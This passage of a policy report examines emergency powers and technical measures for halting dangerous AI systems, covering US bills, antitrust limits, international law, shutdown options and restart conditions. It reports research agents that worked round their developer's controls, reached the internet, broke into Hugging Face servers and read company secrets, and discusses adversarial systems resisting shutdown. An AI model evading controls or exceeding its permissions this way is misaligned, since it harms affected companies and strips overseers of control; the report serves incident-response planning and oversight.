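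The episode shows that a government can take a model off the market quickly if the developer cooperates. But Anthropic chose to suspend the models for Americans too, and a company with better identity checks could have kept serving American users. Controls on who may use a model also do little when nobody outside the company is using it, as in July.

State governments can investigate and sue. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Alabama issued a subpoena on 20 August and California on 30 September. OpenAI had begun stopping its agents on 19 July, a month before Alabama's subpoena. A court can order a company to stop an activity, sometimes within a day, but only after someone brings a case and explains the danger to a judge.

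### The bills before Congress

Three major proposals would give the federal government explicit power to block dangerous models, and a fourth, narrower bill focuses on shutdowns, but none of the four is law.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could order a halt | In what circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) |
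| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose approval a developer would also need before release | The model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Secretary of Commerce | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| "Kill switch" bill | Introduced in July | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure, set out in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a full written finding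 and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of each order. A developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, which would total up to $450 million for a single violation lasting the 45 days of a provisional order. Wilfully ignoring an order would also be a crime.

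The trigger for an order is hard to meet. Like California's law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. On 20 July the Secretary would have known that agents had broken into two companies and destroyed little. To justify an order, the Secretary would have had to argue that the agents might next tamper with the public models on Hugging Face and so damage thousands of businesses. That argument is reasonable, but a company's lawyers would contest it.

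The order would also apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, so as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models are more likely to fall below it. Because the order is addressed to the developer, it would not oblige a compute provider to switch off a thief's machines.

The largest developers would have to hire independent auditors, who would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. The July agents took over groups of Hugging Face's servers in less than a fifth of that time.

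Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A night manager at OpenAI would then know whose order to obey. But if the Secretary hesitated, no other department could step in, and Commerce might be unable to use export controls as it did in June. The clause would also conflict with the kill switch bill, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, under which a different department gives the order.

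That bill has the better trigger because, as Roll Call describes it, loss of control is itself a ground for an order, so officials would not have to estimate deaths or damage. Companies that failed to build in a way to shut a model down would face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and those that ignored an order would face up to $20 million a day. A law that combined this trigger with the FRONTIER Act's time limits and hearings would work better in an emergency than either bill alone.

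*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three major proposals. The Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. The Secretary would gain the power to order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. For over a year, the Secretary could therefore stop a model but would lack the evaluators who would know when to do so. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on approval before release, which might keep a dangerous model off the market but would do less about one that escapes during testing.

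None of the three would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. This is a recent change. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state rules on audits and incident reports, and a September Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

California may gain its own power to order a halt. The state's recommendations, published on 18 November, include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" specifies what evidence is enough. The criticism is fair, though both texts are outlines.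 If two governments could stop the same model, they would also need to agree on which of them decides when it may restart.

### What companies may agree among themselves

A compute provider can often suspend a customer without a government order, because its contract already allows it. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, for example, lets it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to any third party. This would cover most runaway agents on rented machines. But the clause does not require Amazon to act, and a developer that rents whole data centres will have negotiated its own terms, which may be less favourable to the provider.

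Providers could settle the doubtful points beforehand in their customer contracts. A contract might allow the provider to cut a machine's outgoing connections if a national emergency team issues a warning and the provider's own records contain a matching trace. It could also protect the provider from damages if it acts in good faith and reconnects the customer once the suspicion is disproved.

A company can stop its own model without breaking American antitrust law, but agreements between competitors are riskier. The law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to produce less. Three developers that agree to stop their models together might break the law, as might several cloud companies that jointly refuse to serve a customer. A good motive is no defence by itself. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineers'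 society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

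The suit may well fail, because similar public statements do not prove an agreement. It could still make a company's lawyer cautious when a rival's security desk proposes that both companies take a shared tool offline. An emergency halt is much easier to defend than a general slowdown, because it concerns a particular system, lasts for days and responds to a danger that the companies can document. They would be safest if each made its own decision after receiving the same warning, and if they did not discuss prices, customers or release dates.

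The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption broad enough to cover every emergency could also protect an agreement to keep prices high, and Congress would need time to write it. Regulators can issue guidance faster. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the two federal antitrust agencies promised to answer companies' questions about joint health projects within seven days. Even seven days is too slow during an incident, so companies would have to submit their plan beforehand.

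Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as those who sued in September. The Defense Production Act offers better protection. Section 708 lets companies make a voluntary agreement, with government approval and supervision, that they can use as a defence against both private and government antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency completed such an agreement on medical supplies in August 2020, five months after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. An AI agreement would therefore have to be prepared in advance, but it would not need a new law.

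ANCHOR-CI, a forum in which the government can discuss threats with the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, cannot order a halt because it only advises the Department of Homeland Security. Its initial term is two years. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) lists four types of council within it, for individual sectors, threats to several sectors, regions, and industries that fit no existing sector. AI developers and compute providers might fit the last type. Companies could use the forum to write an emergency plan, but it lacks the legal protection of the department council it replaced, so they should not rely on it to shield an agreement to stop.

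### A system in another state

When the machines are abroad and the Security Council is deadlocked, a government can still take several measures without anyone's permission. It can block traffic from the machines at its own networks, order companies in its territory to suspend accounts the machines control, and, subject to its trade agreements, stop chip sales to the host country. If the data centre belongs to a foreign company, that company's home government may be able to order the head office to switch it off remotely. Interfering with the machines themselves needs a stronger justification.

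*Consent* is the simplest legal basis for a halt. If the host government agrees, foreign engineers can enter the data centre or disable the machines remotely. The consent must come from somebody entitled to give it, and the engineers must stay within its terms. Permission to disconnect ten machines does not allow them to copy the disks. Governments could give limited consent in advance, for example by agreeing that a partner may disable a runaway agent if the host's duty officer does not answer within two hours.

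A host that neither consents nor acts may itself be breaking the law. In 1949, after British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. This *duty to prevent harm* requires only a reasonable effort, and it applies only if the host knows about the danger, or has good reason to know, and can do something about it. A detailed warning therefore also has legal value, because the host can no longer claim ignorance. Governments disagree about how far the duty applies to computers. The Netherlands and Germany accept it, while Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet establish a binding rule for cyberspace.

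If the host has broken an obligation, the injured state may respond with *countermeasures*, acts that would normally be illegal but become lawful as a way of making the other state comply. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001, in articles that are not a treaty but that courts often follow:

- The host state must itself have broken international law. A crime by a private company on its territory is not enough.
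- The injured state must first call on the host to comply, and normally give notice and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent measures to preserve its rights without that notice.
- The response must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and free of force.
- It must end when the host complies.

States disagree about whether a state that has not suffered harm may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Estonia argued in 2019 that it may, and France rejected the idea the same year. The question matters to a country like Kenya, which might be attacked by AI agents that only a richer ally could disable.

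The *plea of necessity* does not require any wrongdoing by the host, so it could apply where the host is willing to act but unable to, or where nobody can prove what the host knew. But its conditions are strict. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the host or of the international community. A state that helped to cause the danger cannot rely on the plea. Even if the plea succeeds, the state that invoked it may still owe compensation.

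In discussing the plea of necessity, lawyers often cite the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no state protested. But the ship lay in international waters and was already lost, unlike a working data centre in another country. Hungary's plea failed when it cited environmental dangers to justify abandoning a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that these dangers were too uncertain and distant, and that Hungary had had other ways to deal with them.

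### When the host refuses

Suppose criminals are running a stolen AI model on 40 machines rented from a data centre outside Japan, and the model's agents are shutting down hospital computers in Japan. At 08:00 Japan sends the host government the machines' addresses and extracts from the hospitals' logs, and asks it to disconnect the machines by 14:00. The host government, whose president is a friend of the data centre's owner, replies that the evidence is forged.

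Japan can start blocking the traffic at 08:00 and ask the companies that connect the data centre to the internet to do the same. If this works, there is no longer a legal case for a remote attack on the machines, because the attack would not be the only way to protect the hospitals and would be hard to call proportionate. Blocking could fail if the agents keep changing their route through innocent people's computers.

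By 14:00 the host knows about the danger, can end it by unplugging a cable, and has declined to. If the duty to prevent harm applies, the host has breached it, and Japan can take countermeasures. Japan could suspend an aviation agreement with the host, but that would not help a patient in intensive care this afternoon. It could instead disable the 40 machines remotely. To meet the conditions for countermeasures, Japan should pause the programs and leave the disks intact, avoid other customers' machines, tell the host what it is doing, and let the host restore the machines once the agents are gone.

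A host that rejects the duty will say that Japan has broken the law. Japan could then also plead necessity, because danger to patients within hours is grave and imminent and Japan has by now tried the alternatives. The plea would probably fail if the same machines ran the host's ambulance service, or if Japan had contributed to the danger, for example by letting the thieves take the model from a government laboratory. Japan therefore needs to find out what else the machines do before it touches them. If it cannot, it should only cut the agents' connections.

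Some governments would not see this operation as illegal. Britain holds that a remote intrusion does not automatically violate another state's sovereignty, while France says that an unauthorised intrusion into its systems may. Even a good legal case would not protect Japan from retaliation. The risk might be acceptable against a small host country. If the machines were in the United States or China, few governments would dare to try, and most would be left with diplomacy and blocking the traffic. Bombing the data centre, by contrast, would be a use of force. Without a Security Council mandate, only self-defence against an armed attack could justify it.

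### Who should hold such powers

Emergency powers tend to stay in force after the emergency ends. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, China cut the region off from most of the internet for about ten months. A government with the power to halt AI models could also be tempted to use it against a chatbot because it dislikes the answers voters are getting.

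The companies may shape the rules in their own favour. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Large developers can also better afford the auditors and lawyers that new rules require. They may also know about their rivals' weaknesses. The research that led to the June controls on Anthropic came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models. Nothing suggests bad faith, but if there is time, officials should have someone else reproduce a competitor's finding before acting on it.

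People harmed by a halt may have no say in it. The June controls were aimed at foreigners, so a clinic abroad that used Fable 5 lost access because of a decision in Washington. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the developer can ask for a hearing, but the procedure gives customers no similar right.

But waiting to order a halt also harms others. In July the agents read hundreds of OpenAI's secrets before responders began to shut them down. A government that needed ten days to order a halt would have acted too late to help. Without a public power to order one, people are still subject to interference, because the developer decides alone. In September a coalition of civil society groups told the Senate in a letter that companies cannot be trusted to set safety rules for their own products. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published the letter.

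Emergency powers to stop one identified system for a few days seem justified. They are much harder to justify for pausing a whole industry, which a legislature has time to debate. A narrow power also makes abuse easier to detect, because a judge can check the model, danger and expiry date named in the order.

The time limits in the FRONTIER Act look too long for halt orders. An official could issue a first order lasting 72 hours, but a judge who can read secret evidence would have to approve any extension. As the Act proposes, the government should have to prove its case. It should also have to publish its reasons within weeks, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Hospitals and other essential users, foreign or domestic, should be able to ask for an exception on the first day.

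Compensation is the hardest safeguard to design. Officials may wait too long if the government has to pay whenever an order turns out to be unnecessary, but if it never pays, they may order halts too easily, and companies will hide incidents to avoid them. A workable division would make the developer bear its own losses when its system was out of control, and have the government compensate it when officials ignored evidence they already had. Customers did nothing wrong in either case. A small levy on large developers could pay customers' urgent costs, such as extra staff at a clinic that has to go back to paper, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault.

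## Stop the system and decide when it may restart

Even when a government can order a halt and a company is willing to obey, responders have to choose what to switch off. Powerful AI systems have no single off switch because they run on many computers at once, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Responders' options range from pausing a single run to disconnecting a whole country. They should normally start with the least disruptive measure that is likely to work, and prepare the next one in case it fails.

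### From a paused run to a disconnected country

The times in the table are rough estimates. They assume that the people who can act are on duty, have decided to act and know which system they are looking for.

| Measure | Who can do it | How fast | What else it breaks | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | Developer | Minutes | Little, apart from half-finished tasks | Yes, from the last saved state |
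| Revoke access to tools and passwords | Developer, or the owner of the systems the agent uses | Minutes to hours | Other programs that share the passwords | Yes, by issuing new ones |
| Isolate machines | Their owner or the compute provider | Minutes to hours | Other work on the same machines | Yes, if the disks are intact |
| Lock up model weights | Developer | Hours to days | Products and research that use the model | Yes |
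| Suspend customer accounts | Developer or compute provider | Minutes for one account, longer for thousands | Everything the customers run on them | Yes, though the customers may have lost business |
| Shut a data centre | Its operator, or the power company | Minutes by cutting the power, hours in an orderly way | Every customer in the building | Slowly, with some risk of lost data |
| Restrict networks | Network operators, usually on a government's order | Hours to days | Payments, telephones, public services | The connection, but not the harm |

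A pause usually does little harm because the developer can continue from a saved state, but stopping an agent in the middle of a task can still do damage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists an interruption between the destructive and constructive halves of an operation as one way a stop order can go wrong. For example, an agent moving a clinic's appointments to a new system may have deleted the old list but not yet written the new one. Agents that handle important records should therefore work on a copy.

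Longer pauses are more expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that for two weeks in the summer, the company stopped training its latest models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development for safety reasons. The models were still in training, so no hospital or bank depended on them yet.

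Revoking access stops an agent from acting on other computers even if the model is still running. According to Axios, MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The narrower options matter because an operator who can only stop everything will hesitate longer. Agents that share a password cannot be cut off individually. In early July, OpenAI's research agents shared one login for the company's package server, so the company could not revoke it for one agent without revoking it for all of them.

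To isolate a machine, responders cut its network connections but leave it switched on so that investigators don't lose the contents of its memory. If the customer rented the machine through a reseller, the request to isolate it may have to pass through another company. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* identifies such relays as a source of both delay and non-compliance. The emergency clauses in providers' contracts should therefore cover resellers' customers too.

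Developers secure a model by moving all its copies to storage that very few people can access. In July OpenAI also began changing the encryption keys and stopped work on models derived from the one mainly responsible for the incident. Finding the copies can take longer than moving them, so developers should keep a register of each model's copies and the models derived from it.

Suspending an account may cut off one criminal, or a software firm that supplies 300 hospitals. Developers can suspend an account in minutes, but may need hours to find out who depends on it.

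*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes shutting down a data centre as fairly straightforward technically. Restarting it can be much harder. In September 2025 a battery fire in a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took about 700 public computer systems offline, including many that staff switched off as a precaution. Fewer than half were working again two weeks later. An orderly shutdown does less harm than a fire because the operator can save data and move essential customers first, but this takes hours that responders may not have.

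Governments often restrict networks. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) counts 855 shutdowns in India and 149 in Myanmar. Some governments shut down networks to hinder the opposition during elections, and countries cut parts of the internet during student exams at least 16 times in 2024. Iran has cut access in layers, pushing people off the global internet and onto a censored national network. These cases show that national shutdowns are technically possible, but they also suggest that governments could use an AI emergency as an excuse for censorship.

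*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study by Vermeer (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, finds no central point from which anyone could switch off the internet worldwide. The internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. The directory that translates website names into numerical addresses is more centralised, and nine of the 12 organisations that run its top level have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so if the top level were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day.

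Even a partial shutdown of the internet would disrupt payments, traffic control and emergency services. It would also only contain the AI system, and responders would then have to remove it without the internet. Vermeer suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres could do less harm than measures with global reach, if responders can identify the machines running the system.

### Matching the measure to the danger

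*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to decide how far responders should go. It covers only extreme cases, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. No response plan will help if regaining control is impossible, so such cases have to be prevented. For the rest, the framework distinguishes *accidental* loss of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from *adversarial* loss of control, in which a system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it. It then sorts responses into three classes.

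| Class | Limits on infrastructure that the danger justifies | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None beyond a single data centre | Automatic kill switches, isolation, human approval of important steps | Closer monitoring, isolation, use of other AI systems against it |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
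| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic harm |

Gruetzemacher recommends responding to accidents with *circuit breakers*, which act automatically and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges have one that halts trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 per cent, and it did so four times in March 2020. Against an adversary, officials should instead escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they verify that the danger is over.

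The threshold for each class should be roughly the damage that the response would do. Suppose closing a group of data centres would cost the public €200 million a day, and officials see a 10 per cent chance that agents inside will otherwise do €5 billion of damage that day. The expected damage is €500 million, so closing the data centres is worthwhile. Gruetzemacher writes of acting when the damage exceeds the threshold, which could be read as waiting for €200 million of actual losses. Officials would do better to count only the damage that the shutdown can still prevent.

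Responders will find it hard to distinguish accidents from adversaries in the first hours. Nobody told the July agents to attack Hugging Face, but they worked round OpenAI's controls to reach it. The paper acknowledges that it does not explain how responders would tell the two apart. They could reasonably start with a circuit breaker in either case, because it is quick to reset, and then decide whether to keep it in place. But mistaken stops erode trust just as false warnings do, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*.

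International coordination is the main gap in Gruetzemacher's paper. Gruetzemacher calls it essential in the summary and includes it among the Class 1 measures, but later lists the lack of discussion of it among the paper's most significant limitations. A country could manage a major incident that had spread across borders only with other countries' cooperation or by violating their sovereignty, and the paper does not specify who would call whom.

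The classes also measure how much infrastructure a response disrupts, not how many governments have to agree to it. Disconnecting a dozen rented machines in four countries would probably belong in Class 0 because it would disrupt almost nothing, but it could still fail if one government did not answer.

### Ten providers and one refusal

If a runaway system has copies in ten companies' data centres and can spread again from any one of them, all ten companies must shut it down. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying in time, the chance that all ten comply is about 35 per cent (0.9^10). If each has a 99 per cent chance, that figure rises to about 90 per cent. With 100 companies at 99 per cent each, it falls to about 37 per cent.

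The 35 per cent chance that all ten companies comply assumes that they act independently. If they all wait for the same government's order, they will tend to comply or fail together. In the extreme case they behave like one company, and the chance of full compliance is 90 per cent. One company's compliance can also make another's less likely. For example, a provider might stay open because it expects to win the customers its rivals have switched off. If exactly one of the ten holds out every time, and each is equally likely to be that one, each company still complies 90 per cent of the time, but all ten never comply together.

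So if each provider's reliability is 0.9, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent, but at 0.99 it must lie between 90 and 99 per cent, however the companies influence one another. This is a good reason to make each provider very reliable, with a tested telephone number and a contract that already permits the shutdown. The calculation also assumes that all providers are equally likely to be involved, though a criminal will prefer the host that is least likely to answer.

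In some incidents, a partial shutdown still helps. If agents are flooding hospitals with false requests, stopping nine-tenths of the agents would greatly relieve the hospitals.

Stopping a system is easier because a few companies own most of the hardware. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent the rest from these and other cloud companies. The wider cloud market, which includes ordinary computing, is also concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 per cent of business spending on cloud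 infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. If five providers each comply independently with a probability of 0.99, all five will comply about 95 per cent of the time.

Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the total, not counting smuggled chips or machines they rent abroad. The UN panel's figure of 15 per cent for China covers only the 500 largest AI supercomputers. Neither figure is enough to tell which government could send someone to the building where the chips are, because chips may be in a different country from their owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where the chips are, and American companies often build data centres in other countries.

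The world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The remaining 29 per cent, held by smaller owners, is therefore the equivalent of nearly 6 million H100s, more than 50 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2023. A single copy of a model needs far fewer chips. A model made up of a trillion one-byte numbers fills about a terabyte and fits into the memory of 16 H100s. Concentrated ownership makes it easier to stop a system that runs on a large scale, but does little to help find one copy in a small data centre.

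### Copies that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, but the large cloud companies also run such models for their customers and could stop the same day. Stopping would affect many ordinary businesses but few criminals.

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the gap stays the same, an ability that only a closed model has in July will appear in a model anyone can download in about November. Cutting off access to the closed model therefore gives defenders roughly four months to repair the flaws it exploited, replace weak passwords and warn likely targets. These steps will also help against models they cannot stop.

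The best time to contain an open-weight model is before its release. Barnett and colleagues find no technical obstacle to restricting the release of dangerous models. Models that run only on particular hardware would be useless to most people who copied them, but not even a working prototype exists yet. Once a system has spread to large numbers of personal computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. Among other options, they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid. That could kill people who depend on medical equipment at home, so it makes sense only if the system endangers many more lives.

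Stolen weights are easier to contain in the first days, when there may be only one copy outside the company. The developer can tell compute providers how much memory and how many chips the model needs, so that they can look for recent rentals that match. If they find the copy, the host should isolate the machine and leave the disks untouched until investigators arrive. The investigators have to protect the weights as carefully as the developer did, because a thief can also steal them from a police laboratory. They should keep one sealed copy as evidence and delete the others in front of a witness. Nobody can prove that no other copy exists, so the developer should also tell defenders what the model can do.

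If a host refuses to cooperate, the companies that connect its data centre to the internet may still be willing to disconnect it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, made a more ambitious proposal for advanced chips that work only with a valid licence. The issuer could then stop a machine without the host's help by withholding the licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need better protection against tampering, and Barnett and colleagues rate such mechanisms as far from ready. Every maker of advanced chips would have to build them in. Few governments would want their hospitals to depend on chips that Washington could switch off, so the proposal might push them towards other suppliers.

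### Services that people cannot do without

Suppose a model that helps run emergency departments in 300 hospitals starts stealing passwords. Switching it off at once might protect the passwords but harm patients. The developer may be able to cut off the model's access to other computers but let it keep answering doctors' questions. The developer could also return the hospitals to an older version, if that version does not have the same fault. If neither option is safe, even 30 minutes' notice before a shutdown gives wards time to print their medication lists.

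Gruetzemacher recommends that a circuit breaker disconnect the AI system if the breaker itself fails. This is right for most AI services, but disconnecting a program that balances an electricity grid could cause a blackout. The operator of each essential service should define its safe state beforehand. For the grid, this may be a simpler program supervised by an engineer. Barnett and colleagues recommend similar protection for power grids, stock markets and supply chains, so that a failure in one part does not bring down the rest.

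To prepare, a developer needs a list of its essential customers with telephone numbers that somebody answers at night, and the customers need to practise working without the model. This is probably worth the money. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked areas of work on AI security and put incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness.

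### How states grounded the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019 dozens of states grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, without a UN order. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, sets standards but cannot ground an aircraft. Each state makes that decision for its own airlines and airspace.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 people |
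| 10 March 2019 | Another crashes in Ethiopia, killing 157 |
| 11 March 2019 | China and Indonesia ground the aircraft; the American regulator says it is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union follow |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada and then the United States follow |
| 18 November 2020 | The United States lifts its ban |
| January 2021 | Canada, the European Union and Britain lift theirs |
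| 2 December 2021 | China approves the repairs |
| 13 January 2023 | A Chinese airline carries passengers on the aircraft again |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew the aircraft best and was among the last regulators to act. On 12 March it said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so the next day, after satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. Other regulators had acted only on the resemblance between the crashes. The same may happen with AI, where the developer's home government will have the most information and perhaps the most reasons to wait. Other states can protect themselves in the meantime and make it more awkward for that government to keep waiting.

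Grounding the MAX was easier than halting a popular AI model would be. Fewer than 400 were in service, out of more than 20,000 airliners worldwide, so most passengers could take another plane. An aircraft also cannot enter a country's airspace unnoticed. If Singapore bans an AI model, the model can still attack Singapore from a data centre elsewhere, so national bans protect people only once the state hosting the data centre joins them.

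The return to service is a more useful example. The FAA required new flight-control software, wiring changes, simulator training for pilots, and a test flight for every stored aircraft. It also took back the final inspection of new MAX aircraft, which it had delegated to Boeing. Canadian and European regulators could use American evidence without being bound by the American decision. They carried out their own test flights and added requirements, including a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning.

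After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, regulators let the model keep flying, with new instructions for pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. A second MAX crashed 132 days later, which taught regulators to be careful.

### Conditions for a restart

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests too soon, on 7 July, after repairing the flaws it had found in its package server. According to OpenAI, agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, and over the following days they used another, previously unknown flaw in the attack on Hugging Face.

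After that attack, OpenAI reviewed research tasks one by one, prioritised safety work, and required stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code. Monitoring now uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In mid-August, many tasks were still waiting, and the company was delaying its largest planned training run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave safely.

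These steps and the MAX case suggest six conditions for restarting an AI system after a severe incident.

1. **Cause.** Investigators can reproduce the failure in a closed test, and the repaired system passes that test.
2. **Copies and leftovers.** The developer has accounted for every copy it can reach, replaced every password the system may have read, and deleted the files it left behind.
3. **Monitoring.** Alarms reach someone outside the team that wants the system running.
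4. **A working stop.** Staff have stopped the system in a drill, and essential customers have a fallback.
5. **Stages.** The system starts with few users and tools, and a listed warning sign stops it automatically.
6. **Information.** Victims and affected governments have seen the findings and had a fixed time to object.

Deleting the material that agents leave behind matters because the signing key that agents used on 19 July came from material earlier agents had left on the package server. More generally, Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before removing the threat puts responders back where they started. The paper also recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode", in which they run only for diagnosis until the checks are complete.

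Passing a test is weaker evidence of a successful repair for a model than for wiring. If a fault does not appear in 1,000 independent, realistic test runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 runs in 1,000. A service with a million runs a day could still have up to 3,000 failures a day. To show a rate below one a day, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs. For a fault that could kill people, limiting what the model can access is safer than relying on its improved behaviour.

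The developer has to certify the facts because it knows the system best. But it also loses money every day the system is off, so an outside tester should repeat the most important tests. The tester could be the national AI security institute or an independent laboratory, preferably one that the developer neither chose nor pays directly. If a government ordered the halt, the same authority should lift it after reading the developer's and the tester's reports. If the developer stopped voluntarily, it should still need the tester's report before restarting whenever the incident was serious enough for international escalation. OpenAI plans to clarify who may approve a restart, but only within the company.

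The tester also needs a deadline, perhaps ten days for a first answer. The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months, and a hospital cannot wait that long to learn whether to buy a replacement. Partial approval would often be enough. The tester could decide within days whether a model may answer questions, and take several months to decide whether it may use other computers.

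Other states will want to make their own decisions, and the first to allow a restart may put the rest at risk. That state should share the test results beforehand, and the developer should at first offer the model only in countries that have approved it. This limit would not protect the other countries if the model escaped again, so their experts should be able to question the tester before the restart. A country that refuses approval should give its reasons, because a developer that knows which test its model failed at least knows what to repair. After China approved the repairs to the Boeing 737 MAX, more than a year passed before the first passenger flight there, and outsiders could not easily tell how much of the delay was due to safety, the pandemic or the trade dispute with Washington.

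## Arrange help in advance, as central banks do

Even after a dangerous system is stopped, someone must restore the hospital computers it damaged and repair the flaws it exploited. A country without enough engineers, computing power or capable AI models will have to ask others for them, and negotiating a contract and price during an attack could take longer than the attack itself. Central banks faced a similar problem with dollars and prepared for it with *swap lines*, standing agreements under which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for that bank's own currency. In 2008 and 2020 they lent hundreds of billions of dollars this way without waiting for the UN.

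### Ten billion dollars for 84 days

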